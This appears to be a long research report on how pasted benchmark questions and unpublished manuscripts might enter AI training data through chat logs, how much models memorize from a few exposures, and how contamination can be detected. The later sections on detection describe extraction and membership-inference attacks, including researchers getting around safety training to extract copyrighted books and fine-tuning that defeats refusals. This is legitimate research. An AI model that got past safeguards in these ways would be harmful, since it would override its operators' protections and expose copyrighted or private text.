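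Each way of collecting conversations for a public log attracts different users. Yan and colleagues suspect that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Their own dataset avoids this because users had their conversations first and shared them later, but people choose which chats to share. The shared chats average 4.6 turns, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.6 in WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages in the shared chats as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both datasets, cautions that differences between them also reflect different countries and model versions.

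Public logs probably underrepresent unpublished research. A mathematician with a half-finished proof has little reason to paste it into a free service that announces it will publish the logs, but might well paste it into a paid ChatGPT account. Benchmark questions are overrepresented, at least in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because people came there to test models. Scaling up from that log to ordinary traffic would therefore overestimate the number of test questions and underestimate the number of manuscripts.

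Companies could settle much of this from their own logs. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design studies of Claude usage: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and check the results. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's skew towards casual and creative use.

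Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Claude read each conversation and answered a fixed list of questions about it, and software then grouped and counted the answers. The outside researchers received only descriptions of the groups and their sizes, not the conversations.

The three studies were about collaboration, users' feelings and productivity, but the same method could estimate how often people test a model with exam-like questions. If one conversation in a thousand did so, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 250 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 12% of its true value. Recognizing unpublished tests like the chemist's would be harder, because they look like ordinary questions. Researchers would also need to allow Claude an answer such as "nothing notable", since Anthropic warns that if Claude is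 required to judge every conversation, it will do so even when the conversation gives no basis for a judgment.

The method could not trace an individual manuscript because the software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A proof that one person discussed in hundreds of chats would therefore be missing from the results. Anthropic plans to raise these minimums substantially. The pilot also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample of coding sessions came only from users who had allowed training, so every session was eligible for training, but the results don't show which ones Anthropic trained on.

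### A worked estimate

The calculation below is an illustration, not a measurement. It multiplies the number of pasted items by the share that survives each step:

items in training = pasted × eligible share × selected share × share surviving filters

Suppose users paste 1,000 test questions into a chat product, once each. One guess is that a fifth of the questions are in temporary chats or in the accounts of people who have opted out, which leaves an eligible share of 0.8. The selected share could be anywhere from 0.001, if the company trains on one eligible conversation in a thousand, to 1, if it trains on all of them. Between half and nine-tenths of the selected questions then pass the filters.

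The low estimate is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.4 questions, so probably none get through. The high estimate is 1,000 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 720. Nearly all of this range comes from the selected share, which varies a thousandfold, while the filters change the result less than twofold. With the audit's 260,000 test and development samples instead of 1,000 questions, the estimates range from about 100 to about 187,000.

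Published selection rates cover only developers who train on public logs. Zheng and colleagues built two training sets of 45,000 and 39,000 conversations from their million, or about 4% each. *Tulu 3* used 100,000 of the 241,307 GPT-4 prompts from WildChat, or 41%. Its developers needed a large share because they had few real conversations to choose from.

ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). TechRound reported that OpenAI has confirmed a figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is about 912 billion a year. If 80% of them are eligible for training, selecting one in a thousand would yield about 730 million prompts.

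One year of ChatGPT prompts is far more than post-training seems to need. *Tulu 3* used fewer than a million prompts for its main round of example-based training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on a recent family of Nvidia models, gives figures that imply about 23 million post-training samples. If OpenAI filled a set of that size entirely with prompts chosen at random from one year of ChatGPT use, it would select about one in 32,000.

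Pretraining has room for more chat text, even though nearly all of its data comes from the web. If a newer model trained on 20 trillion tokens and 1% of them came from chats, that would be 200 billion tokens. At about 70 tokens per prompt, the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, this would cover roughly 0.4% of a year's eligible prompts.

For a product as large as ChatGPT, a selected share between 0.00003 and 0.004 is more plausible than one near 1. The 1,000 pasted questions would put between 0.01 and 3 items into training. A company with less traffic could easily be selecting a much larger share. A company that favors hard technical questions, as Meta's pipeline partly does, could select the chemist's questions at many times the average rate. A thumbs-down might also raise the odds of selection if the company collects rated conversations for training.

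The share of test material that gets through the filters depends mainly on whether the company knows the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search of all the training data for runs of eight tokens from benchmark questions. The developers then removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. They found little contamination, not counting reworded questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes an added check, in which a language model judges whether text similar to a benchmark question is a copy, a paraphrase, or a leak of the answer or the method. The developers removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data, which matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those they checked.

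So a survival rate of 0.5 may be much too high for a famous benchmark that users paste unchanged, while even 0.9 may be too low for the chemist's unpublished questions, because no developer can search for them.

### A popular benchmark and a single manuscript

The estimate assumes one copy of each question. In practice, thousands of people may paste the same benchmark question, and one researcher may paste the same lemma every day for months. If the company selects each copy with probability p, independently of the others, it passes over a given copy with probability 1 − p and over all k copies with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it selects at least one is therefore:

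1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.001, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 0.1% for one copy and 63% for 1,000. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of copies while k × p is small, then levels off. In the table, 0.00003 is the post-training figure for ChatGPT, and 0.04 is roughly the rate at which Zheng and colleagues selected from their own log.

| Chance of selecting each copy | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
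|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Questions from a popular benchmark can be selected even at the lowest of these rates. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains 8.9% of GSM8K, or about 117 questions in two million prompts, which is at least one prompt in 17,000. ChatGPT receives two million prompts in about 70 seconds. If its users were a thousand times less likely than the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M to paste a GSM8K question, they would still paste about 145 a day, or 53,000 a year, of which about 42,000 would be eligible. At p = 0.00003, the chance that OpenAI would select at least one of them in a year is about 72%. At p = 0.001, it would select about 42 copies. But GSM8K is on every developer's list of tests to search for, so a filter would probably remove most of the unaltered copies.

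A manuscript normally has one author and few copies. If a mathematician pastes a draft into ChatGPT once, the chance that the company selects it is 0.1% at p = 0.001 and 0.003% at p = 0.00003. But people usually work on a proof over several chats. A mathematician who starts five new chats every working day for six months, and pastes the central lemma into each one, creates 650 copies. The chance that the company selects at least one of them is 48% at the higher rate and about 2% at the lower.

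The formula exaggerates the effect of repetition if the company removes near-identical texts, as Meta does, because 650 copies may then count as one. If a draft changes from week to week, fewer of its versions would be removed. The company might then select an early version with a mistake in it, or a fragment that is little use without the rest.

Copies from the same account aren't independent. If the mathematician has opted out, the chance that any copy gets through is zero, however many there are. If a person's settings are unknown, the chance can't exceed the share of accounts eligible for training, 80% in this example. That limit doesn't apply to a thousand copies from a thousand different people, because some of those people will almost certainly have left training on.

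Questions in the same chat also get selected together. Suppose the chemist has left training on and puts her 200 questions into 200 separate chats. At p = 0.001, there is an 18% chance that the company selects at least one chat, and it would most likely get a single question. If she instead puts 20 questions into each of ten chats, the chance falls to 1%, but a selected chat brings in 20 questions. The expected number is 0.2 questions in both cases, far below the thirty additional questions that the new model got right. For her own chats to explain the whole gain, the company would have to have trained on at least 15% of her questions, and the model would have to have learned all thirty answers, many from a single copy.

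## What a model keeps from a few exposures

Even if a company trains a model on the chemist's questions, the model may learn little from them. Researchers can measure how much a model learns from test material by training one version with it and another without it, then comparing their scores. The difference is the exposure effect, the change in a test score caused by training on the test's content. The models in these experiments are much smaller than the best commercial ones, and most of them trained on each question many times.

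### An experiment with private facts

In LeakScale, Singh gives the same question to a model that trained on it and to a matching model that didn't. This rules out the possibility that models do better on leaked questions only because those questions are easier.

LeakScale consists of 2,048 new programming tasks, half in the database language SQLite and half in Python. Each task leaves out one value and offers four candidates. For example, a task might be to find all records with a value of at least some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the candidates. Each task also has a unique code, which a private registry pairs with the correct candidate. Nothing in the task reveals the pairing, so a model that hasn't trained on the registry can only guess, and will be right about 25% of the time. Singh ran each program with all four candidates on hidden data, and kept a task only if one candidate always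 gave the right output and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of the data.

Singh then split the tasks in each language in half and trained two adapters for each model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Singh trained adapter A on the registry entries for one half of the tasks, adapter B on the entries for the other half, and both on the same unrelated material.

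Every task therefore has one adapter that trained on its fact and one that didn't, and the model made 16 attempts with each. If it picked the right value 6 times with the adapter that trained on the fact and 4 times with the other, the exposure effect for that task would be 37.5% − 25% = 12.5 percentage points. Singh averaged these differences over all the tasks in each language for two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B (7 billion and 31 billion weights).

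| Model and language | Accuracy without the fact | Accuracy with the fact | Effect (points) | After paraphrase | After restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |
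| Mean | | | +6.33 | +6.28 | +4.05 |

Paraphrasing the tasks made almost no difference on average, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after Singh renamed the tables, columns and data fields. But every version kept the task's code, a label the model could use to retrieve the fact. The chemist's questions have no such label, so a model might find it harder to connect a paraphrase with what it had learned.

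The training was far more intensive than a single paste could be. The model trained on each fact 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, one of them identical to the test prompt. These examples made up between 8% and 19% of the adapters' training data.

Even so, the models recalled few of the facts. If a model either recalls a fact or guesses with a 25% chance of being right, a gain of 6.33 points means it recalled about 8% of them (0.0633 ÷ 0.75). It might have recalled more under other settings, because Singh applied the adapters at reduced strength and had the models choose their answers with some randomness. The facts were also arbitrary, whereas a model can sometimes work out the answer to a chemistry question. The 6-point average is therefore a poor predictor of results on the chemist's test.

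### How many copies it takes

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023), which Singh cites, found that models memorize more when a text appears more often in the training data, when the model is larger, and when the prompt contains more of the text.

A model may need to see a long answer many times before its test score rises. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, with 344 million weights, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. In a training run of 20 trillion tokens,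 a single copy would make up about 0.000007%.

One copy did raise the probability that the models assigned to the official solutions, though the models still couldn't write the solutions out. In nearly all cases, the probability rose above the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimate clean training could reach with unlimited computing power. That estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from very small models.

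To recite a solution, a model has to get every token right. If it gets each one right with 99% probability, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiment, making the models choose words more randomly also reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. After 316 copies, the largest model's accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of around 400.

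Multiple-choice questions need fewer copies, because the model only has to rate the right option above the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of small models, between 4 and 144 times each. In a model with 774 million weights, four copies raised accuracy by about 15 points. They inferred that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. In preliminary runs with single copies, the difference was often one or two points, within the margin of error.

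The effect of a copy also depends on the size of the model and the amount of other text it trains on. When Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points to the score of the model with 124 million weights and 20 points to the score of the one with 1.6 billion. Training on more text reduced the effect. Twelve copies added 18 points to the smaller model's score when it trained on about 5 billion tokens, but nothing measurable when it trained on about 37 billion.

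In an older experiment, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on up to 20 copies of four tests. On three of the tests, scores peaked at around ten copies and then fell, in some cases below the clean model's score. The later experiments mostly found that more copies meant higher scores.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) worked closer to commercial scale in *Hubble*, training models of up to 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They chose at random which texts to insert and how often, from once to 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three benchmarks. The same number of copies generally had less effect in the models trained on 500 billion.

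If one copy adds one to three points, a new model trained once on all 200 of the chemist's questions would answer two to six more of them correctly, well short of thirty. Commercial models are much larger than the ones in these experiments, which should make the effect bigger, but they also train on far more text, which should make it smaller. None of these experiments shows which matters more at that scale.

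### Early and late in training

Much of what a model learns from a few copies fades as it trains on other text. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions during one short stretch of a small model's training and then continued with new text. After about 12 billion more tokens, five times the standard amount for a model of that size, the model had no measurable advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model kept part of its advantage, so forgetting seems to require new text.

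They found the same fading in OLMo-7B, an open model with nearly 7 billion weights. Adding four copies of each question to its training data raised its scores on four benchmarks by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone.

One cause is weight decay, a common technique in which the training software shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. With constant settings, the share of an adjustment that is left after T steps is:

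(1 − γλ)^T

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% of an adjustment remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot test questions even faster than this formula predicts. Using the formula as a rough guide, they estimated that Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data.

A model has less time to forget text it sees late in training. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts in different quarters of training. Models that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end, while models that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than models that saw them throughout. This matters for conversations because companies often use them in post-training, the last stage of training.

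Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can also make a model retain more from a few repetitions. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) trained adapters in ten passes over 300 multiple-choice questions that the models had got wrong. Afterwards, the models could recite answer options from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, so well that a simple text comparison could identify the trained questions almost perfectly. The researchers did not measure how much the training raised the models' scores.

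Models remember repeated text better when the copies are spread out over training. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found this by training models on translation tests in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, and Bordt and colleagues found it with multiple-choice questions. Bunched copies raised the score sharply but the effect then faded, while evenly spaced copies produced the largest gain at the end of training. Developers commonly shuffle their pretraining data, so copies of a popular question would usually be spread out.

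A model can seem to have forgotten test questions and still benefit from them later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing models with up to 4 billion weights on 25 billion more tokens, placing five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test in the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Both groups then went through post-training on separate practice problems that contained no test questions, and the contaminated models pulled ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4. A company that checks for contamination only at the end of pretraining could miss this effect.

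Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that their heavily contaminated models assigned lower probabilities to the test solutions they had memorized after being fine-tuned on MATH practice problems. The two results may be compatible, because these models still had the solutions memorized when fine-tuning began, so there was more to overwrite. Both experiments used small models, and it is unclear which result would hold for a commercial one.

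### Questions without answers

The chemist usually pastes her questions without the answer key. Kocyigit and colleagues tested whether training on questions alone raises a model's score. They used translation, where the original sentence is the question and the official translation is the answer, and trained models on original sentences alone, translations alone, or both together in the test's format. Training on both raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches the official one. Training on original sentences alone had no consistent effect, even with 100 copies.

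When the researchers placed the original and its translation in separate parts of the training data, the models gained more than from translations alone, but less than from complete pairs. Leaking a question in one chat and its answer in another might therefore do some of the damage of leaking them together.

Jiang and colleagues also found that including answers usually matters, though less consistently. On a reading test, their GPT-2 models scored 9.1 out of 100 without contamination, 9.8 after training on the test's texts, and 11.5 after training on the texts with questions and answers. But on a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, training on the texts alone helped more than training on the texts with answers. These models were so weak that, without contamination, they did no better than guessing on the film reviews.

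Both experiments inserted the unanswered texts without instructions, so neither directly tests Balloccu and colleagues' argument that a question is more useful for training when the user has included instructions.

Questions from chats usually come with answers. The log contains the chatbot's reply, and a company may have another model write a new one, as Meta does. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture that included test questions with answers from a more advanced model. Its average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks was 47.23%, compared with 38.41% after fine-tuning without those questions. On the chemist's test, a gain of 8.82 points would mean about 18 more correct answers. This could happen even if she never pasted her answer key, provided that the company's model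 could write good enough answers.

### When the logged answer is wrong

A chatbot's mistakes may also end up in the training data. None of these experiments directly tests whether a model learns an error from its predecessor's answer, but they show that models learn statements whether or not they are true. The correct values in LeakScale were arbitrary, so wrong ones would presumably have been just as easy to learn. The models in *Hubble* learned the birthplaces and universities of invented people.

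If a company trained the new model on the old model's wrong answer to question 12, the new model would probably be more likely to repeat the mistake. Logged errors are therefore a poor explanation for the thirty additional correct answers. The wrong answer might also never reach the new model, since a pipeline like Meta's drops the reply that the user received.

The chemist's corrections could have the opposite effect. When she writes that the second product is the right one, the chatbot will often agree and explain why. Even if the model is trained to predict only the chatbot's replies, the reply that agrees with her contains the right answer. But the model can copy that answer from her message, so training on the reply would probably change the weights less than if the model had to supply the answer itself.

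### Ratings and rewards

A company that collects rated conversations can fine-tune a model on the replies people liked. It can also train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use the predicted ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning. A third method, direct preference training, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of replies or labelled examples, so that it becomes more likely to write the kind people prefer.

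Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, compared how much text models memorize under each method, using a few thousand synthetic Python programs. They gave the model the beginning of a passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model's continuation differed from the original by no more than about 10% and a model that hadn't trained on the passage did worse. They planted file paths containing made-up personal names in some programs to imitate private information.

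| How the model trained on the data | Program text memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the text | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The last row comes from different models, so the comparison is not exact. The difference between the first two rows is still large, which makes sense because a reward model passes on only a score for each reply, and that score carries very little information about the text the reward model was trained on. Direct preference training uses the text itself, though models trained this way retained almost none of the file paths.

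The model also memorized few of the questions used as prompts in reinforcement learning, fewer than 0.5% even after 70 passes. Wang and colleagues found no significant gain in test scores when they included test questions in a short round of reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers included half of a test in this stage, a check based on the probabilities that the model assigned to the text was little better than chance at identifying which half.

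However, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model has already memorized. In the experiment by Pappu and colleagues, 43% to 47% of the program passages memorized in fine-tuning were still memorized after reinforcement learning.

What happens to the chemist's question 12 after a thumbs-down therefore depends on how the company uses the rating. If the company uses it only to train a reward model, the next chatbot will probably retain almost none of the wording. If it has a model rewrite the bad answer and trains the chatbot to prefer the rewrite, as Jin and colleagues did, the chatbot could memorize the rewrite. But Pappu and colleagues measured only near-exact copying. A reward model that had learned which product was right could still steer the chatbot towards that answer without passing on any sentences.

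### Sentences, answers and ideas

Suppose a company trains a new model on the mathematician's chats about an unpublished proof. If the model can recite the central lemma, it has learned a sentence. If it can state the correct bound when someone asks for it in different words, it has learned an answer. If it can use the trick behind the proof to solve another problem, it has learned an idea. The experiments cover sentences well and answers fairly well, but they hardly cover ideas.

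Models show signs of having learned a passage before they can recite it. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of a model with 8 billion weights, four copies of a passage were enough to raise the probability the model assigned to it. Exact recitation became measurable only at 16 copies.

Models can learn answers better from reworded versions of a text than from exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of their invented biographies. The larger of these models could supply personal details when given only a name, and with many copies it did so more accurately than the model trained on identical text. A mathematician might therefore teach a model the content of a proof more effectively by pasting a slightly different draft every week than by pasting the same draft each time. Models also retained some facts from a biography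 and missed others, so a model could learn the bound without learning the conditions under which it holds.

Training on reworded exam questions from MMLU, by contrast, did not help the models answer the originals. In WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, training on one sentence made the models worse at the other. They seem to have linked the answer to the wording and repeated it even when the meaning had changed.

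Wei and colleagues also inserted chat logs between named users whose assigned personalities showed only in what they wrote. After training on 64 copies, the larger model could match a description of a personality to the right username out of ten at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When given a username and asked for the personality, it did little better than guessing. Models can thus learn something that a chat only implies, but in this experiment that took many copies and depended on which way the question was asked.

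There is little evidence on whether a model learns ideas from a few exposures. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in the MATH problems so that a model would need the method instead of the memorized solution, and scores fell back to almost zero. Their models were too small to solve competition problems on their own, so the result shows little about whether a larger model would have learned the method.

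Kocyigit and Yildirim found a hint of broader learning. After reinforcement learning, their contaminated models also did better on a modified version of the mathematics test that had not been in the training data. They suspect the models benefited from good examples in the same format as the test. This falls short of learning a new idea, because the test consists of school mathematics and the models could already solve many problems of that kind.

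None of these experiments planted an unpublished method in chat logs and checked whether a model later used it on a different problem. Such an experiment would need problems that a model can't solve without the method, just as a model can't solve Singh's tasks without the registry.

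## What tests on released models can detect

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the chemist can't search it for her questions. She can only query the finished model and look for signs that it was trained on them. Researchers have developed several methods for this, mostly to detect books, web pages and published benchmarks.

Researchers often grade a method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

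### Completing a text

The simplest method is to give the model the beginning of a text and see whether it continues word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the tester enters the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token text and counts the text as extracted only if the model produces the other 50 exactly. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), the accepted minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a model can produce shorter matches just by being good at predicting English. Many exam questions are too short for this test.

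Tests that require an exact match also miss near-copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model had practically no chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing it with at most five small edits.

Testers can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but not which wrong answers the question writer chose. If the model supplies the hidden option word for word, the question was probably in its training data, unless the option is an obvious mistake that any examiner would include.

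### Word probabilities

A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so membership inference relies on weaker traces, usually in the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. Texts from the training data tend to get higher probabilities, but so do clichés and legal boilerplate that the model has never seen in that exact form. Some methods try to correct for this. Min-K%, for example, uses only the least predictable tokens, and another method compares the model's probabilities with how much a compression program can shrink the text.

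A stronger approach is to train other models with and without the text and see which group the model being tested resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tried this on models with up to a billion weights. It worked better than chance, which would give an AUC of 0.5, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider can't do this properly for a commercial model, since it would mean training many similar models on similar data.

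Detection is easier for a whole dataset than for a single text, because weak signals from many texts add up. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output. The model predicts the next token of a text twice, first from the text alone and then after seeing three excerpts from the same dataset. The excerpts usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text, because they reveal its style and vocabulary, but tend to worsen them on memorized text. In one patent text from the training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, while in a patent text from after training they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

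The paper compares several methods on eleven open models with known training data and up to 14 billion weights. The last column shows how many of the datasets used in training each method detects when it is set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the datasets that were not used.

| Method | Needs probabilities | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the text | Yes | 0.59 | 12% |
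| Min-K% | Yes | 0.60 | 13% |
| Comparison with compression | Yes | 0.76 | 15% |
| Effect of excerpts on probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 70% |
| Completing the text | No | 0.73 | Not reported |
| Effect of excerpts on the next token | No | 0.95 | 89% |

The last result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The datasets that the models hadn't trained on were all newer than the models, so the method could partly be detecting differences in date or subject. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such differences wouldn't easily explain why relevant excerpts make predictions worse.

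The method failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied like assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but datasets that they had very likely trained on scored about the same as material from 2026. One reason may be that strong models already predict most ordinary text correctly, so the excerpts can change few predictions. The method also requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some companies no longer allow on their newer models.

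### The order of the questions

The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so a model that hasn't trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other. Testers can compare the model's probability for the published order with its probabilities for, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model hasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of ranking first. The test's false positive rate is therefore known in advance, which is rare among these methods.

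But the test needs token probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it works only if the model trained on many of the questions in sequence. Users who paste questions one at a time, or choose a few from the middle, destroy the order. It also fails if the order isn't arbitrary, for instance if the questions get harder.

The chemist could use this to test whether a model trained on her chat. She would paste twenty questions into one chat in a random order that she uses nowhere else. If a later model assigns that order an unusually high probability, it most likely trained on that chat. She would need access to the model's probabilities, and the company would have to keep all twenty questions together.

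### Canaries

A canary is a unique string that an author plants in a text. If a model later produces the string, the model must have trained on text that contained it. The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests published in 2022. Its makers wanted developers to search for the string and exclude any page that contained it from their training data.

Several models have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus among earlier models, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among more recent ones. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from Gemini's output that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The output isn't enough to support this, because other benchmarks and blog posts about testing AI have copied the string, and Gemini could have learned it from a page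 with no test questions. A Google employee replied that the company filters out text containing known benchmark questions, whether or not a canary is present. That approach would remove a copied question that has lost its canary, but keep a blog post that contains only the string.

Users who paste a question into a chat rarely include the canary. The chemist could add one to her own questions, but a company's filters might remove a string of random characters as junk. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers who audit their own models have a language model write canaries that resemble the surrounding data, with enough randomness in the word choice to make each one unique. In one experiment, the canaries were invented emails hidden among real emails from the energy company Enron.

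### Long passages from commercial models

The clearest evidence that commercial models retain specific texts comes from attempts to extract books from them. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried this on four models, counting only long passages that nearly matched the original. They obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the models' safety training. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, yielded 10% of the text or less.

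A chatbot's refusal to recite a text is poor evidence that it hasn't memorized the text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave GPT-4o plot summaries of excerpts from 81 books and asked it to write the excerpts. It never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries of other books. Given summaries of the test books, the fine-tuned models produced exact passages, some more than 460 words long. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so practice at the task doesn't explain the result.

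The paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is less secure. It counts every match of five or more words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper objects that five words are far too few and that the summaries may reveal phrases from the book. Cooper also says the paper lacks control experiments, though at least one version compares the books with unrelated ones and reports that chance matches fall well below the results. That comparison doesn't test whether the summaries reveal phrases.

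Figures in the paper support part of Cooper's objection. When the researchers fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, the matches covered 48.5% of a book on average. Only 5.6% of the matched words were in passages of more than 50 words, which is less than 3% of the average book. But for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, passages that long made up 68.9% of the text that GPT-4o was tested on, far too much for coincidence.

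Liu and colleagues found that more popular books yielded more text. Such books probably appear in the training data many times, in full and in quotations. A manuscript that one mathematician pasted into a few chats would leave a much weaker trace, which the same methods could easily miss.

### How later training hides the evidence

Wang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on test questions and trained it further with reinforcement learning on clean data. Three simple detection methods based on word probabilities had an average AUC of 0.73 before this second step and 0.58 after it, and the AUC kept falling as training continued. The contaminated model still scored higher after both steps, averaging 45.6% on six tests, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same steps without the test questions.

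The cause seems to be clipping, a common technique that limits how far each training step can change the model. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident in its answers to all the questions, which narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. When the researchers switched clipping off, the AUC of one method fell by about 2 points out of 100 instead of 14. Four more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the contamination. Lau and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and direct preference training left most traces of the pretraining data intact.

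Contamination at the end of training can be even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took models that already reasoned step by step and fine-tuned them on test questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but nearly all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it hadn't seen. A further problem was that testers had only the questions and final answers, not the worked solutions the model had trained on.

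Translating test questions can also hide evidence of contamination. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU and tested them in English. All four scored higher, and Mistral 7B gained the most, rising from 57.7% to 69.0%. A membership inference method based on word probabilities never did better than chance, and asking the models to fill in hidden options gave no consistent evidence of contamination. The models trained on more translated questions were also trained on more text overall, so practice with the format may explain some of the gain.

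Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. In one model, the share of questions with three matching answers rose from 9% to 80% after it trained on half of the translated questions. But a model that understands all three languages well would also give matching answers, so the check can only raise suspicion.

### ChatGPT's early gains

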